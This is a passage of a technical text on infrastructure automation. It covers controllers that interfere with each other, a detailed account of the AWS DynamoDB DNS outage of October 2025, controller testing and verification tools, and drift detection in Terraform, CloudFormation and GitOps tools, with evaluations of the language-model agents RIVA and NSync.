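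In other cases, one controller removes something that another still needs. *A Network-State Management Service*, by Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, gives an example from data-centre networks. A group of servers connects to the rest of the network through two switches and can safely lose either one. One program shuts down switch A because it is corrupting data, assuming that B will carry the traffic. At the same time, another program shuts down B to upgrade its software, assuming that A is working. As with the changes that exposed the shop's invoices, each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they disconnect the servers.

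### Two autoscalers and one load

Controllers can interfere even if they never change the same setting, because one may change a quantity that the other measures. Suppose the shop runs four copies of its web program, and customers create a constant total load of 4 processor cores. Each copy uses 1 core and has 2 reserved, so it uses 50% of its reservation. One autoscaler changes the number of copies to keep this percentage at 50%. To reduce waste, a colleague adds another autoscaler that resizes each reservation so that the copies use 80% of it.

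With *n* copies, *r* reserved cores per copy and a total load *L*, the share of the reservation in use is:

*U* = *L* ÷ (*n* × *r*)

The two autoscalers then apply these rules, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

new *n* = ⌈*n* × *U* ÷ 0.5⌉

new *r* = *L* ÷ (0.8 × *n*)

If they take turns, the system changes as follows:

| Action | Copies | Cores reserved per copy | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2.00 | 50% |
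| Resize | 4 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Add copies | 7 | 1.25 | 46% |
| Resize | 7 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Add copies | 12 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Resize | 12 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Add copies | 20 | 0.42 | 48% |

The load has not changed, but the shop now runs five times as many copies. Every resize brings the share in use back to 80%, so the other autoscaler multiplies the number of copies by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and rounds up, until the number reaches a limit. If each copy uses 25 connections, the shop's database would reach its limit of 100 and start refusing connections at the first increase, from four copies to seven.

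Giving both autoscalers a target of 50% would stop the growth but leave the number of copies undetermined, because one large copy would meet the target as well as a hundred small ones. A better solution is to base the number of copies on a metric that resizing does not affect, such as requests per second. Real autoscalers often ignore small differences or wait between changes, which slows the process. The release notes for version 1.35 of Kubernetes (2025) describe resizing a running copy without disrupting it, which could let the resizing loop act more often.

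Even a single autoscaler can get into a feedback loop. In another case that Liu and colleagues collected, a program that was starting up used all the processing power it had requested. The autoscaler treated this as customer demand and added copies. Those copies also used all the power they had requested while starting, so the autoscaler kept adding more until it reached the maximum number. In the original report, there were more than 150 copies.

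### The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025

A conflict between copies of the same controller started a 14-hour outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The controller was part of the automation that manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, so the automation updates its DNS records constantly.

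A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan that lists the load balancers to use and the share of traffic for each. Three other programs, called Enactors, write the plan into DNS. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that the work can continue if one group fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then updates DynamoDB's addresses one after another.

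The following account comes from a conference talk by Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock for each address so that only one Enactor can change the address at a time. If the lock is taken, an Enactor waits before trying again. On 19 October, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The table shows the sequence with invented plan numbers. All times below are Pacific.

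| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then waits for a lock | Working elsewhere | 109 |
| Still waiting | Applies plan 145 to every address | 145 |
| Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| Continues its work | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor used the result. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was many versions older than plan 145, even though plan 110 was now in use. At 11:48 PM the main address record became empty. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name received a valid reply with no address in it.

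Normally the next plan would soon have repaired the record. But every update also had to set a rollback record pointing to the plan that had just been in use, so that staff could return to it. That plan no longer existed, and the Enactors' code could not handle its absence, so all further updates failed.

By 12:38 AM engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. Many of their recovery tools relied on a working Enactor. Howard said they could have fixed the records without those tools, but that repairing some of the tools first was faster. They restored the records at 2:25 AM, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as old DNS replies expired.

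#### How the failure spread to other controllers

EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, uses a manager program that holds a lease on each physical machine, a claim that expires unless the program renews it. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Customers' running servers were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew so many leases across the region that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 AM every machine in the region had a lease again.

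The delay had also created a backlog of network settings for new servers. Health checks began testing servers whose settings had not arrived, so a working server could fail one check and pass the next. The load-balancing service removed servers from DNS after each failure and restored them after each success. This extra activity overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic failover so that all the healthy servers could return to service. EC2 was working normally by 1:50 PM.

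Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, waited even longer. When credentials on their machines expired, automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not start new ones. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors in every region while it fixed the fault. According to Howard, engineers had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and deployed it worldwide by 28 October. AWS also announced safeguards against incorrect DNS plans, a test of EC2's lease recovery, a limit on incoming work based on queue length, and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

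### Testing controllers

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reproduce such a sequence. Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing the necessary timing. Sun and colleagues' tool, Sieve, creates unusual timings deliberately. It records what a controller does in a normal run. In later runs, it crashes the controller between two steps, shows it an old state, or hides some changes from it, and compares the results with those of the normal run.

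The comparison matters because most of these bugs do not cause visible errors. A search for crashes and error messages would have found only five of the 46 bugs Sieve found. One bug left a MongoDB controller without an encryption certificate, and the database then used insecure connections internally. Testing every possible old state would have required more than 140,000 runs for one controller, so Sieve skips states that could not affect the result. Each of the ten controllers took less than seven hours to test on 11 machines.

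*Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests controllers that manage a particular application, such as a database. It gives a controller many different goals and checks whether the controller reaches them, recovers from errors and withstands mistaken instructions. OAT (Gu, Tang and colleagues, *Who Watches the Watchers?*) focuses on the commands that a controller sends to its application.

| Tool | Controllers tested | New bugs | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
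|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 10 | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| Acto | 11 | 56 | 42 | 30 |
| OAT | 6 | 86 | 53 | 28 |

These totals come from the original papers. Acto's total later passed 80, according to an article by its developers for USENIX. The same researchers worked on several of these tools. The counts show that widely used controllers contain many serious bugs, but not how often these bugs cause failures in practice.

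Gu, Tang and colleagues also studied 412 failures that users had reported in 13 application controllers. In 215 of them, the controller dealt incorrectly with something outside itself. Only nine of these involved another controller that users had added to the cluster, while 91 involved the application that the controller managed. One controller read a Kafka setting as the text "1000", compared it with the number 1000, and restarted Kafka every two minutes to correct the supposed difference. Developers of a PostgreSQL controller discovered three conditions for safely switching to a standby database only after three failures.

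Conflicts between controllers may therefore be a small part of the problem, at least where one controller alone manages an application. But the sample probably underrepresents such conflicts. It comes from reports about individual controllers, and a user whose system fails because two controllers conflict may not know which project to report the failure to. The sample also excludes cloud providers' internal systems, such as the one that failed at AWS.

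### Proving that controllers work

Model checking explores every possible sequence in a simplified version of the system, whereas testing covers only the sequences that a tool tries. Kivi applies model checking to six Kubernetes controllers and events such as machine failures, and reports any sequence that breaks a rule the user has chosen, such as a minimum number of copies. It found the fault in each of eight test cases based on real failures, and no fault needed more than three machines and six copies to appear. Small models may therefore reveal many faults in large clusters, although eight cases are too few to establish this.

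Kivi also found two new faults in the descheduler. One of them, which a maintainer confirmed, helps explain the endless cycle of removals. The descheduler checked each spreading rule separately, so it never detected that no arrangement could satisfy them all.

AWS had no formal model of its DNS automation until after the outage, when engineers wrote one in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change. The model showed that the original design was correct but that the code had gradually departed from it in small details. Engineers used an AI assistant to compare the model with the code and find the differences that mattered. Howard concluded that an early model would not necessarily have prevented the outage. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) addresses the problem of systems departing from their models by comparing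 a cluster's behaviour with a model while the cluster is running.

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, prove properties of the controller's actual code. Their main property is:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

Here *d* is a goal, desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current goal, and match(*d*) means that the live state matches *d*. The symbol □ means "always, from now on", and ◇ means "eventually". In words, if the goal stops changing, the controller will eventually make the live state match it and keep it that way.

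The team proved this for three controllers that can manage real applications. Each line of program code needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof. The proofs allow any number of crashes and other faults but assume that the faults eventually stop. The proofs also depend on what other controllers do. For example, two controllers with opposite goals for the same port can't both satisfy the formula.

### Remedies and their costs

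#### One owner per setting

The simplest way to keep controllers from pursuing opposite goals is to let only one controller change each setting. When several copies of a controller run for reliability, Kubernetes normally elects one to act while the others wait. This prevents conflicts between copies, but one copy has to do all the work. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) tries to remove this limitation. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) requires earlier controllers in a chain to base their decisions on the state held by later ones.

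A team has to give each controller a signal that the others do not disturb, as well as its own settings to control. The shop's two autoscalers already had separate settings, since one controlled the number of copies and the other their size, but they still interfered with each other.

#### Version checks at the moment of writing

A version check can stop a controller from overwriting a newer change. The controller reads a setting together with its version number, and the database accepts the new value only if that number is still current. Otherwise the controller must read the setting again and re-evaluate its change.

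The Enactors had part of this protection. Each update checked that the Enactor still held the lock, but not that its plan was still newer than the one in use. Checking the plan's age in the same update would have blocked plan 110. Staff could still restore old settings by issuing them as a new plan.

Version checks work less well when many programs try to change the same setting, because a slow program's changes may be rejected repeatedly, leaving it further behind. A check also protects only the settings it covers. In the shop, a program about to open port 8080 could confirm that the firewall rule had not changed without detecting that someone had just let the web server read invoices.

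Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe Garen, a system that extends the check to the other settings that a decision depends on. It then makes all of a controller's related changes together or none of them. The team analysed 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that maintainers often rejected fixes because the fixes would slow the system down or break existing uses. Garen resolved 17 bugs that were still open and increased response times by less than 3%.

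Kubernetes has adopted a more limited check. In version 1.36, four built-in controllers do not act on an object until their local copy includes their own last change to it (Kubernetes, 2026). They can still miss recent changes by others. The design document, *KEP-5647* (Kubernetes, 2025), also proposes reading the live state before disruptive actions. It warns that an error in the new check could make a controller stop working on an object altogether.

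The same idea can apply to language-model agents. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a gateway that checks, just before an agent's tool runs, that the tool's registration and target have not changed since the agent received permission to use it. If the gateway can't reach the registry, it blocks the call, so a registry outage also stops the agents' work.

#### Leases

An ordinary lock can block every other controller if its holder crashes. A lease avoids this by expiring, but a long lease delays recovery after a crash and a short one needs frequent renewal. Suppose a manager needs a lease on each of 100,000 machines and can renew 200 leases a second, so that a full round takes 500 seconds. If each lease lasts 300 seconds, the first ones will expire before the round ends, and the manager will never hold leases on all the machines at once.

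A program that holds a lease may also freeze, lose the lease to another program, and then resume as if it still held it. Preventing it from writing then requires a version check in addition to the lease.

#### A shared arbiter

*A Network-State Management Service* describes Statesman, a Microsoft system in which each program reads the observed state of the network and proposes a new state instead of changing the network directly. Statesman rejects proposals that are impossible or that conflict with others, and combines the rest into a target state. It accepts the target state only if that state satisfies invariants that engineers have written, for example that every group of servers stays connected. In the example with two switches, Statesman would approve one shutdown and refuse the other.

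Statesman also records which settings depend on which, so that it can detect less obvious conflicts. For instance, a program cannot route traffic through a switch while another is upgrading the switch's software. When proposals conflict, Statesman can accept the latest one or the one from the program with the highest priority. By 2014 it was running in ten Azure data centres, where it managed more than 1.5 million variables describing the state of switches and links. A round of checks took less than 10 seconds even in the largest data centre, which had 394,000 variables.

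An arbiter comes closest to preventing harm from accumulated change, because it checks the combined result before any changes are made. But every program has to go through it, so programs that used to change the network directly have to be rewritten. It can enforce only the invariants that someone has written down. It may also reject two proposals that a different arrangement could have satisfied, although Sun, Mahajan and colleagues found such cases uncommon. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) describes a similar coordinator for Kubernetes that passes conflicts its rules cannot settle to a machine-learning system.

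#### Limits on removal

A limit on removals gives people time to intervene when a controller is wrong. During the AWS outage, failed health checks led to the termination of servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' small programs, while EC2 still had trouble starting replacements. If a controller could remove at most 10% of the servers an hour, a false alarm would do much less damage. But if half the servers really had failed, the same limit would leave broken servers in use for hours.

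A rule against deleting the plan in use, or against leaving the record empty, would have kept DynamoDB's address record from being emptied. A percentage limit would not have, because the clean-up needed to delete only one plan to empty it.

Engineers can also stop a controller completely. By 5:38 AM on 20 October, AWS had turned off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region, because the same fault could have appeared in any of them. The existing records kept working, but the automation could no longer bring new capacity into use.

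## Detecting drift and deciding what to do with it

A drift detector reads the live system, compares it with the files and reports the differences. Unlike a controller, it does not correct them, so a person has to decide what to do. A difference may be a mistake that an engineer forgot to undo or a repair that the system still needs, and people can rarely tell which from the settings alone.

### How Terraform finds differences

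Some vendors' web pages say that a Terraform plan never inspects the live system. By default it does, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. For the online shop, a plan would go through these steps:

1. Terraform asks the provider for the current settings of every resource in the record, using the identifiers stored there.
2. It puts the answers into a temporary copy of the record. If the provider can't find a resource, Terraform treats it as deleted.
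3. It compares each setting in the files with the same setting in the temporary copy.
4. It lists what it would have to create, change, replace or delete to make the two match.

For a resource *r* and a setting *a*, let *D*(*r*, *a*) be the declared value and *L*(*r*, *a*) the live value. Apart from deleted resources, the procedure can find only this set of differences:

{(*r*, *a*) : *r* is in the record, *a* is in the files, and *L*(*r*, *a*) ≠ *D*(*r*, *a*)}

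Declared and live values also differ when someone has edited the files but not yet applied the change, so a team that runs a plan every night to look for drift should use the files from the last deployment. The plan command can return 0 for no differences, 1 for an error and 2 for differences, so a script can raise an alarm without interpreting the full output.

A plan shows drift as proposed changes. In an example from HashiCorp, someone changes a server's tag from "v1" to "v2" in the console, and the next plan would change it back to "v1". An engineer who approves that plan without asking where "v2" came from reverses a colleague's change, perhaps without noticing.

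How much Terraform reports about changes made outside Terraform depends on its version. IBM's *New Feature* explains that before version 0.15.4 Terraform updated its record silently. From then until version 1.2 it listed every outside change, which produced too much output for large systems. Newer versions mention an outside change only if it relates to something the plan would modify. A refresh-only plan, which updates the record without changing the infrastructure, is the better way to review all outside changes to recorded resources.

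Engineers can also limit a plan to selected resources. HashiCorp advises against doing this routinely because drift elsewhere can go undetected.

### CloudFormation's separate check and its newer preview

AWS added drift detection to CloudFormation in November 2018 (AWS, 2018). It checks a stack, which is a group of resources that CloudFormation manages together. For each property set in the stack's file, CloudFormation reads the live value and reports whether the property is missing, has a different value or has an extra list item. It then labels each resource as in sync, modified, deleted or not checked. If any resource is modified or deleted, CloudFormation marks the whole stack as drifted.

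For seven years this check was separate from the preview that engineers saw before a deployment. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives an example of the danger. A team deploys a small program with 128 MB of memory, and during an outage an engineer raises this to 512 MB in the console. Later, a developer unaware of the fix changes the memory setting in the file to 256 MB. This doubles the value in the old file but halves the memory the live program has, which could bring the outage back. The preview that AWS introduced in November 2025 shows all three values.

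A deployment that uses the new preview also resets drifted resources that the edit did not touch. A one-line change to a tag could close a port that someone had opened months earlier, although the preview would show this beforehand. If the deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the live settings from just before the deployment, not those in the previous file, so any emergency fix is kept.

AWS lists 27 resource types, including two kinds of bucket policy, that support drift detection but not the new three-way preview. For these, CloudFormation still compares the new file with the old one.

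### What detectors miss

Terraform cannot detect a resource that is missing from its record, such as the shop's second bucket, because it has no identifier to look up. Yang and colleagues explain that cloud providers have no central list of a customer's live state. Each service reports on its own resources, and a program usually has to know that a server exists before it can request its settings. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* gives the example of user accounts created by hand. An intruder who created a new account for later use would leave all declared settings unchanged, so the plan would be empty.

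Drift detection also cannot check some settings of known resources. CloudFormation cannot compare passwords, because the provider never returns them. According to AWS, it also cannot compare a Lambda function's source code with the code in the file, and it skips the property that identifies an encryption key because one key can have several names. An engineer could replace a function's code in the console, and CloudFormation would not report the change as drift.

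CloudFormation's "in sync" label can be misleading. A stack gets it even if none of its resources support drift detection. Drift detection also skips nested stacks (stacks inside other stacks) unless someone checks them separately.

Changes that someone makes and reverses between two checks leave no difference to find. An older version of HashiCorp's documentation says that its hosted service checks each workspace, a set of resources with its own record, about every four hours. Suppose checks run every *T* minutes and someone opens a port at a random time for *d* minutes, where *d* is less than *T*. The chance that a check finds the port open is:

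*d* ÷ *T*

If checks run every 240 minutes, a port open for 30 minutes has a 12.5% chance of being detected. If engineers open it on ten separate occasions, the chance that at least one check finds it open is about 74%.

The interval can be much longer in a busy workspace. HashiCorp cancels a check if someone starts a Terraform run during the check, and doesn't retry until the next period. It warns that frequent runs may prevent checks from happening at all. It also pauses checks after a failed run, even one that only previewed a proposed edit, until a later run succeeds. The workspaces that change most often, including any in which agents keep starting runs, may therefore get the fewest checks.

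### Scans compared with audit logs

Some commercial tools look for unrecorded resources by scanning a customer's whole cloud account, which requires querying every type of resource in every region. Even checking known resources takes many queries. The largest project that Yang and colleagues tested had 1,930 resources. At one query per resource, checking it every four hours would take 11,580 queries a day, and checking it every five minutes would take more than 555,000. Providers limit queries, and HashiCorp suggests turning checks off in some workspaces if the checks reach the limit.

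Checking audit logs avoids much of this work. Services such as AWS CloudTrail record the requests that reach the provider, whether they come from the console, a terminal or Terraform. A log can reveal a bucket created outside Terraform or a port that was open for ten minutes. It can also show who made the change, which helps a reviewer find out why.

Finding the log entries that record changes takes some effort. In Yang and colleagues' test scenarios, the smallest project produced an average of 183 entries per scenario, fewer than 10 of which recorded a change. The largest produced 3,736, of which about 8 did. Entries may also arrive out of order, so an "open port" entry that arrives after a "close port" entry doesn't prove that the port is open.

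Logs are a poor way to find faults that began without a relevant request. If a provider's error creates a server without its firewall group, the log will contain a normal request to create the server, but a scan will find the group missing. A log that begins this year also won't explain a permission from 2021. Using both logs and scans covers more cases. AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check* describes an AWS rule that automatically runs CloudFormation's drift check periodically and after configuration changes.

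### False readings and faults in the tools

A detector can report drift when nobody has changed anything. CloudFormation treats 1024 MB and 1 GB as different values, for example, and sometimes reports a provider's default settings as additions. HashiCorp's *Terraform Run Succeeds but Infrastructure Drift Appears in Subsequent Plans* describes a case in which Terraform automatically installed a newer version of a provider's plugin. The new version had different defaults, so Terraform reported drift in unchanged infrastructure.

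Acting on some false drift reports can do harm. In HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, a learner changes the region in Terraform's settings from Ohio to Oregon. Terraform looks for the server in Oregon, doesn't find it and reports it as deleted. If the learner approved the update, Terraform would remove the running server from its record and could no longer detect changes to it.

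Missing permissions can have a similar effect. Some providers return "not found" when a program isn't allowed to read a resource. Terraform may then plan to create a resource that already exists, according to a HashiCorp support page. A security team could accidentally cause this by removing a read permission from the deployment pipeline.

Reverting falsely reported drift can also undo another team's approved work. Suppose one of the shop's stacks declares the web server's role, and a second stack attaches a permission to that role. CloudFormation's new preview treats the permission as drift in the first stack and can remove it. The second team's next drift-aware deployment could put it back, and the two teams could keep undoing each other's changes, like two controllers with opposite goals.

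Bugs in infrastructure-as-code tools also cause real differences. Abuzakuk and colleagues cite a study of these bugs, *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program* (Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2024), and note that such bugs can cause servers to start without the right firewall groups or apply permissions to only some of the intended services. Programs that reconcile continuously have bugs too. Sieve and Acto found dozens in Kubernetes controllers.

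#### Checking the same fact in two ways

Language-model agents that look for drift depend on the same fallible tools. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a tool that keeps a list of machines and their addresses and tests whether a machine is reachable. If the network reassigns an address, the tool contacts a different machine and reports that the original one is healthy. The agent receives a well-formed answer and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

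The RIVA system requires evidence from at least two different tools before it draws a conclusion. One agent chooses a property to verify, such as whether a server can receive messages. A second agent picks a way to test it, runs the test and adds the result to a shared history. The first agent then asks for a different test of the same property and compares the results. For instance, RIVA could read a program's log with the normal Kubernetes command and then open the log file on the machine itself.

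The team tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents, with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared it with a single agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. In some tests, they made the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance metrics return nothing, without an error message. They ran each task five times.

| Agent | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
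|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one test per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tests per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tests per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring two tests raised the success rate considerably, but RIVA still failed about half the tasks. Requiring three made it fail every task, because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. A practical version would need to report a less certain conclusion when it runs out of tests.

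RIVA's higher scores with broken tools are odd. They may be partly due to chance, and removing the long logs may also have helped the agents concentrate on more useful data. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the single agent, which also sometimes improved with broken tools. However, RIVA's success at locating a fault fell from 40% to 20% when tools were broken.

The benchmark also covers faults in running applications, so the results are weak evidence of how well RIVA would compare Terraform files with a live system. An empty answer is probably easier to doubt than a plausible wrong one. A second test helps only if it can fail independently of the first, because two tools that read the same outdated copy of the cluster's state would give the same wrong answer.

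### How common drift is

No good public figure exists for the share of cloud resources that differ from the files that define them. The available figures come from companies that sell related products, and most are counts of direct changes or results from surveys of engineers' experience.

The best of them comes from Datadog (2024), which collects data on customers' activity through its monitoring products. At least 38% of organisations using AWS had deployed something or taken a sensitive action by hand in a production console within a 14-day period. Manual changes are therefore common even over two weeks, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them caused drift. Some organisations may not have described those resources in code, and others may have updated the code afterwards. A later edition of the research found that use of infrastructure as code on AWS was high but that many teams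 still made changes in the console.

Firefly, which sells drift detection, surveyed hundreds of infrastructure professionals for its 2026 report. According to *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (Firefly, 2026), 48% of teams made out-of-band changes to production several times a week. One in five had no process for detecting or correcting drift, and only 7% could correct it automatically in under an hour.

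Firefly's figures for the harm drift causes are less clear. Its article says 35% of respondents linked drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year, while the summary page, *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), says a third linked it to one costly incident. The summary also says drift caused significant downtime for 8%. The engineers answered from memory, and Firefly benefits from high numbers because it sells drift detection. The survey is stronger evidence that out-of-band changes are routine than of how many outages they cause.

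### Revert, adopt or record an exception

After finding real drift, a team can revert the live system to match the files, adopt the change by adding it to the files, or record an exception that permits the difference. In its guidance, HashiCorp leaves the choice between reverting and adopting to the team that runs the application, and acknowledges that correcting every difference can create a lot of extra work.

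AWS's examples show why a program cannot easily make this choice. In the memory example, AWS recommends adopting the engineer's 512 MB because it ended an outage. In another, a developer opens port 22 to one address to debug a program and forgets to close it, and AWS recommends reverting the change. Both are console edits that allow more than the file does. The recommendations depend on why each engineer made the change, which a list of differences wouldn't include.

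#### One night at the shop

Suppose the shop's files limit ports 8080 and 22 to the office, and an attacker has taken over an office laptop. At 2 AM an engineer notices someone using the laptop to read files through the diagnostic page, and closes port 8080 completely. A colleague at home offers to help but cannot log in to the server, so the engineer opens port 22 to all addresses. They stop the attack for the night but do not update the files.

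| Port | In the files | Live at 3 AM | After automatic reversal | After automatic adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8080 | Office only | Closed | Office only | Closed |
| 22 | Office only | Anyone | Office only | Anyone |

Automatic reversal closes port 22, the login port, to outsiders, but it also reopens port 8080 to the office, where the attacker still controls the laptop. Automatic adoption keeps port 8080 closed but records port 22 as open in the files. Drift detection then stops flagging port 22, a rebuilt server will have the same open port, and a later reader may assume that someone approved it.

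The best response is to adopt the first change and revert the second, but that requires someone to treat them separately and know why the engineer made them. A short note written at 2 AM would help more than a better comparison of settings. Without one, the audit log can at least identify the engineer and show that the two changes came minutes apart.

The team could reduce the risk by setting different defaults for different kinds of change. It might automatically reverse a change that exposes a port to the internet, and hold a change that closes one for a person to review. This rule would handle this night correctly, but it would fail if the open port were staff's only way to reach a server during an outage, or if closing a port had cut off customers.

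#### Exceptions

Exceptions are appropriate for settings that a program is supposed to change, such as the number of servers under an autoscaler. In Terraform, an engineer can list settings under `ignore_changes`, and plans then ignore differences between the files and the record for those settings. CloudFormation's drift-aware deployments have some built-in exceptions, including accepting an autoscaler's changes and keeping tags that the files never mentioned, because other systems may use those tags to decide who gets access.

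A broad exception hides other drift. If the shop told Terraform to ignore its whole list of firewall rules to keep one temporary rule, later plans would not propose closing any other port that someone opened. Terraform's option also has no expiry date, so the team needs its own reminder to remove the exception. Without one, the exception can last as long as the forgotten permissions that produce the ratchet.

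### Continuous reversal in GitOps tools

Terraform usually reverses drift only when someone runs the next apply, which may be days later. A GitOps controller, which keeps the live system matched to approved files in a repository, can reverse drift within minutes or seconds.

Reversing a change quickly helps when the change is a mistake or an attack. If the controller closes an open port after two minutes, an intruder has much less time to use it than if the port stays open until the next deployment. Fast reversal also discourages engineers from using the console as a shortcut, because their changes do not last.

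The same speed can be harmful during an emergency. If the shop used such a controller, port 8080 might reopen while the engineer was investigating. The engineer might conclude that the first attempt to close it had failed, or that the attacker had reopened it. To make the fix last, the engineer would have to add it to the repository or pause the controller first. A team that requires two approvals for every edit therefore needs a faster procedure for emergencies, or its staff will pause the controller and may forget to restart it.

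Argo CD and Flux, the two best-known GitOps controllers for Kubernetes, handle drift differently. Argo CD reports live changes but reverses them automatically only if a team turns on its self-heal option. Flux reapplies the configuration files at an interval the team chooses. Either can conflict with an autoscaler if the files specify the number of copies of a program, so teams normally leave that number out or tell the controller to ignore it.

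Continuous reversal also enforces whatever the files contain, even when it is unsafe. After the shop's September edit, a GitOps controller would have kept port 8080 open to the internet, reopening it if an engineer had noticed the danger and closed it by hand.

### Adopting changes automatically with NSync

Adopting a change by hand is slow because an engineer has to find everything that changed, work out which lines of code should describe it, and import any new resources into Terraform's record. NSync, a system by Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and AWS, uses a language model to do this from audit logs.

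NSync first removes requests that only read information and keeps one copy of each request that a program had to repeat. A model then labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. Request names can be misleading, since `CreateTags`, for example, only updates an existing resource. Fixed rules then reduce the list to its lasting effects, so attaching a disk to a server and detaching it again cancel out.

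That reduction makes sense for updating files, but it discards information that a security team might want. A disk attached for ten minutes may have been there long enough for someone to copy data. NSync also treats user account details as noise, although knowing who made a change could help a reviewer decide whether to keep it.

An agent then edits the Terraform files. It can't test its edits by applying them, because a mistake would alter the live system. Instead, after each round of edits, it checks a read-only report that lists the resources that still differ from the files and where each one appears in the code. Another tool makes it review all its edits for unnecessary or invented changes. After a successful repair, it can save what it learned, such as the correct format for importing a certain kind of resource, in a text file for that project.

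#### The test

The researchers measured NSync's accuracy on 372 scenarios with known correct answers. They took five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources, and collected typical changes from AWS's operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for a server. They added others by hand. A language model wrote each change into a copy of the project's files, and the researchers deployed the copy to confirm that it worked. NSync then received the original files and the deployment log, and had to produce files that matched the changed system.

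The baseline agent used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary tools for editing files and running commands. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

| System | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in three | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 71% | 690,000 |
| NSync without saved lessons | 76% | 95% | 400,000 |
| NSync | 80% | 97% | 470,000 |

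The baseline often failed because it relied on ordinary Terraform plans. These describe how to make the live system match the old files, so the agent sometimes concluded that it should undo the change it was supposed to adopt. The read-only report made the largest difference. Without it, NSync's three-attempt accuracy on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

The 97% figure counts a scenario as solved if any of three attempts was correct, and the researchers could check each attempt against a known answer. An engineer with three different patches has no such answer and may choose the wrong one, so the figure is less useful in practice. For a system that makes a single attempt, the relevant figure is 80%, so one patch in five would be wrong. The model dates from early 2025, and a current one might do better.

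A more accurate model would not solve the problem of deciding which changes to keep. NSync's report assumes that the files should adopt every difference, and Yang and colleagues leave distinguishing wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. Their test counted a patch as correct if it reproduced the live system. By that standard, the correct patch for the night at the shop would close port 8080 and open port 22 to the whole internet.

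NSync would be safer if it drafted pull requests but didn't merge them. A reviewer would then see both firewall changes in one short edit and could reject the second. But the reviewer would need to know that the patch describes changes already made to the live system, so rejecting it leaves port 22 open until someone reverts the change there too.

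## Checking the state that a change would produce

Comparing the files with the live system cannot show whether either is safe. To find out, a tool has to work out the complete configuration that would exist after a change and test it against an invariant. Let *S* be the present configuration, *c* a proposed change and *I* the invariant. Judging the result instead of the edit means accepting the change only if this holds:

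*I*(*c*(*S*)) is true

Here *c*(*S*) is the configuration after the change. On the shop's test server, this check would have rejected whichever of the three changes came last. But someone would have had to state the invariant, and the tool would have needed accurate information about all three settings.

### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing rules about permitted configurations as programs that accept or reject a change automatically. One open-source tool for this is the Open Policy Agent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it evaluates rules in a language called Rego against data in JSON, a common text format, and returns a decision to whatever program asked for one. Terraform can export a plan as JSON, so a pipeline can submit every plan to the tool before the apply step. The shop might use this rule:

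reject the plan if it contains a firewall rule *f* with source(*f*) = 0.0.0.0/0 and port(*f*) ≠ 443

The range 0.0.0.0/0 covers the whole internet, and 443 is the usual port for encrypted web pages. The rule would have blocked both the February edit to port 8443 and the September edit to port 8080. It resembles a scanner's rule, but the team writes it for its own system, and it checks the plan, which contains most final values even where the files only refer to variables. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) also uses a Terraform plan with the Open Policy Agent to check code that language models write.

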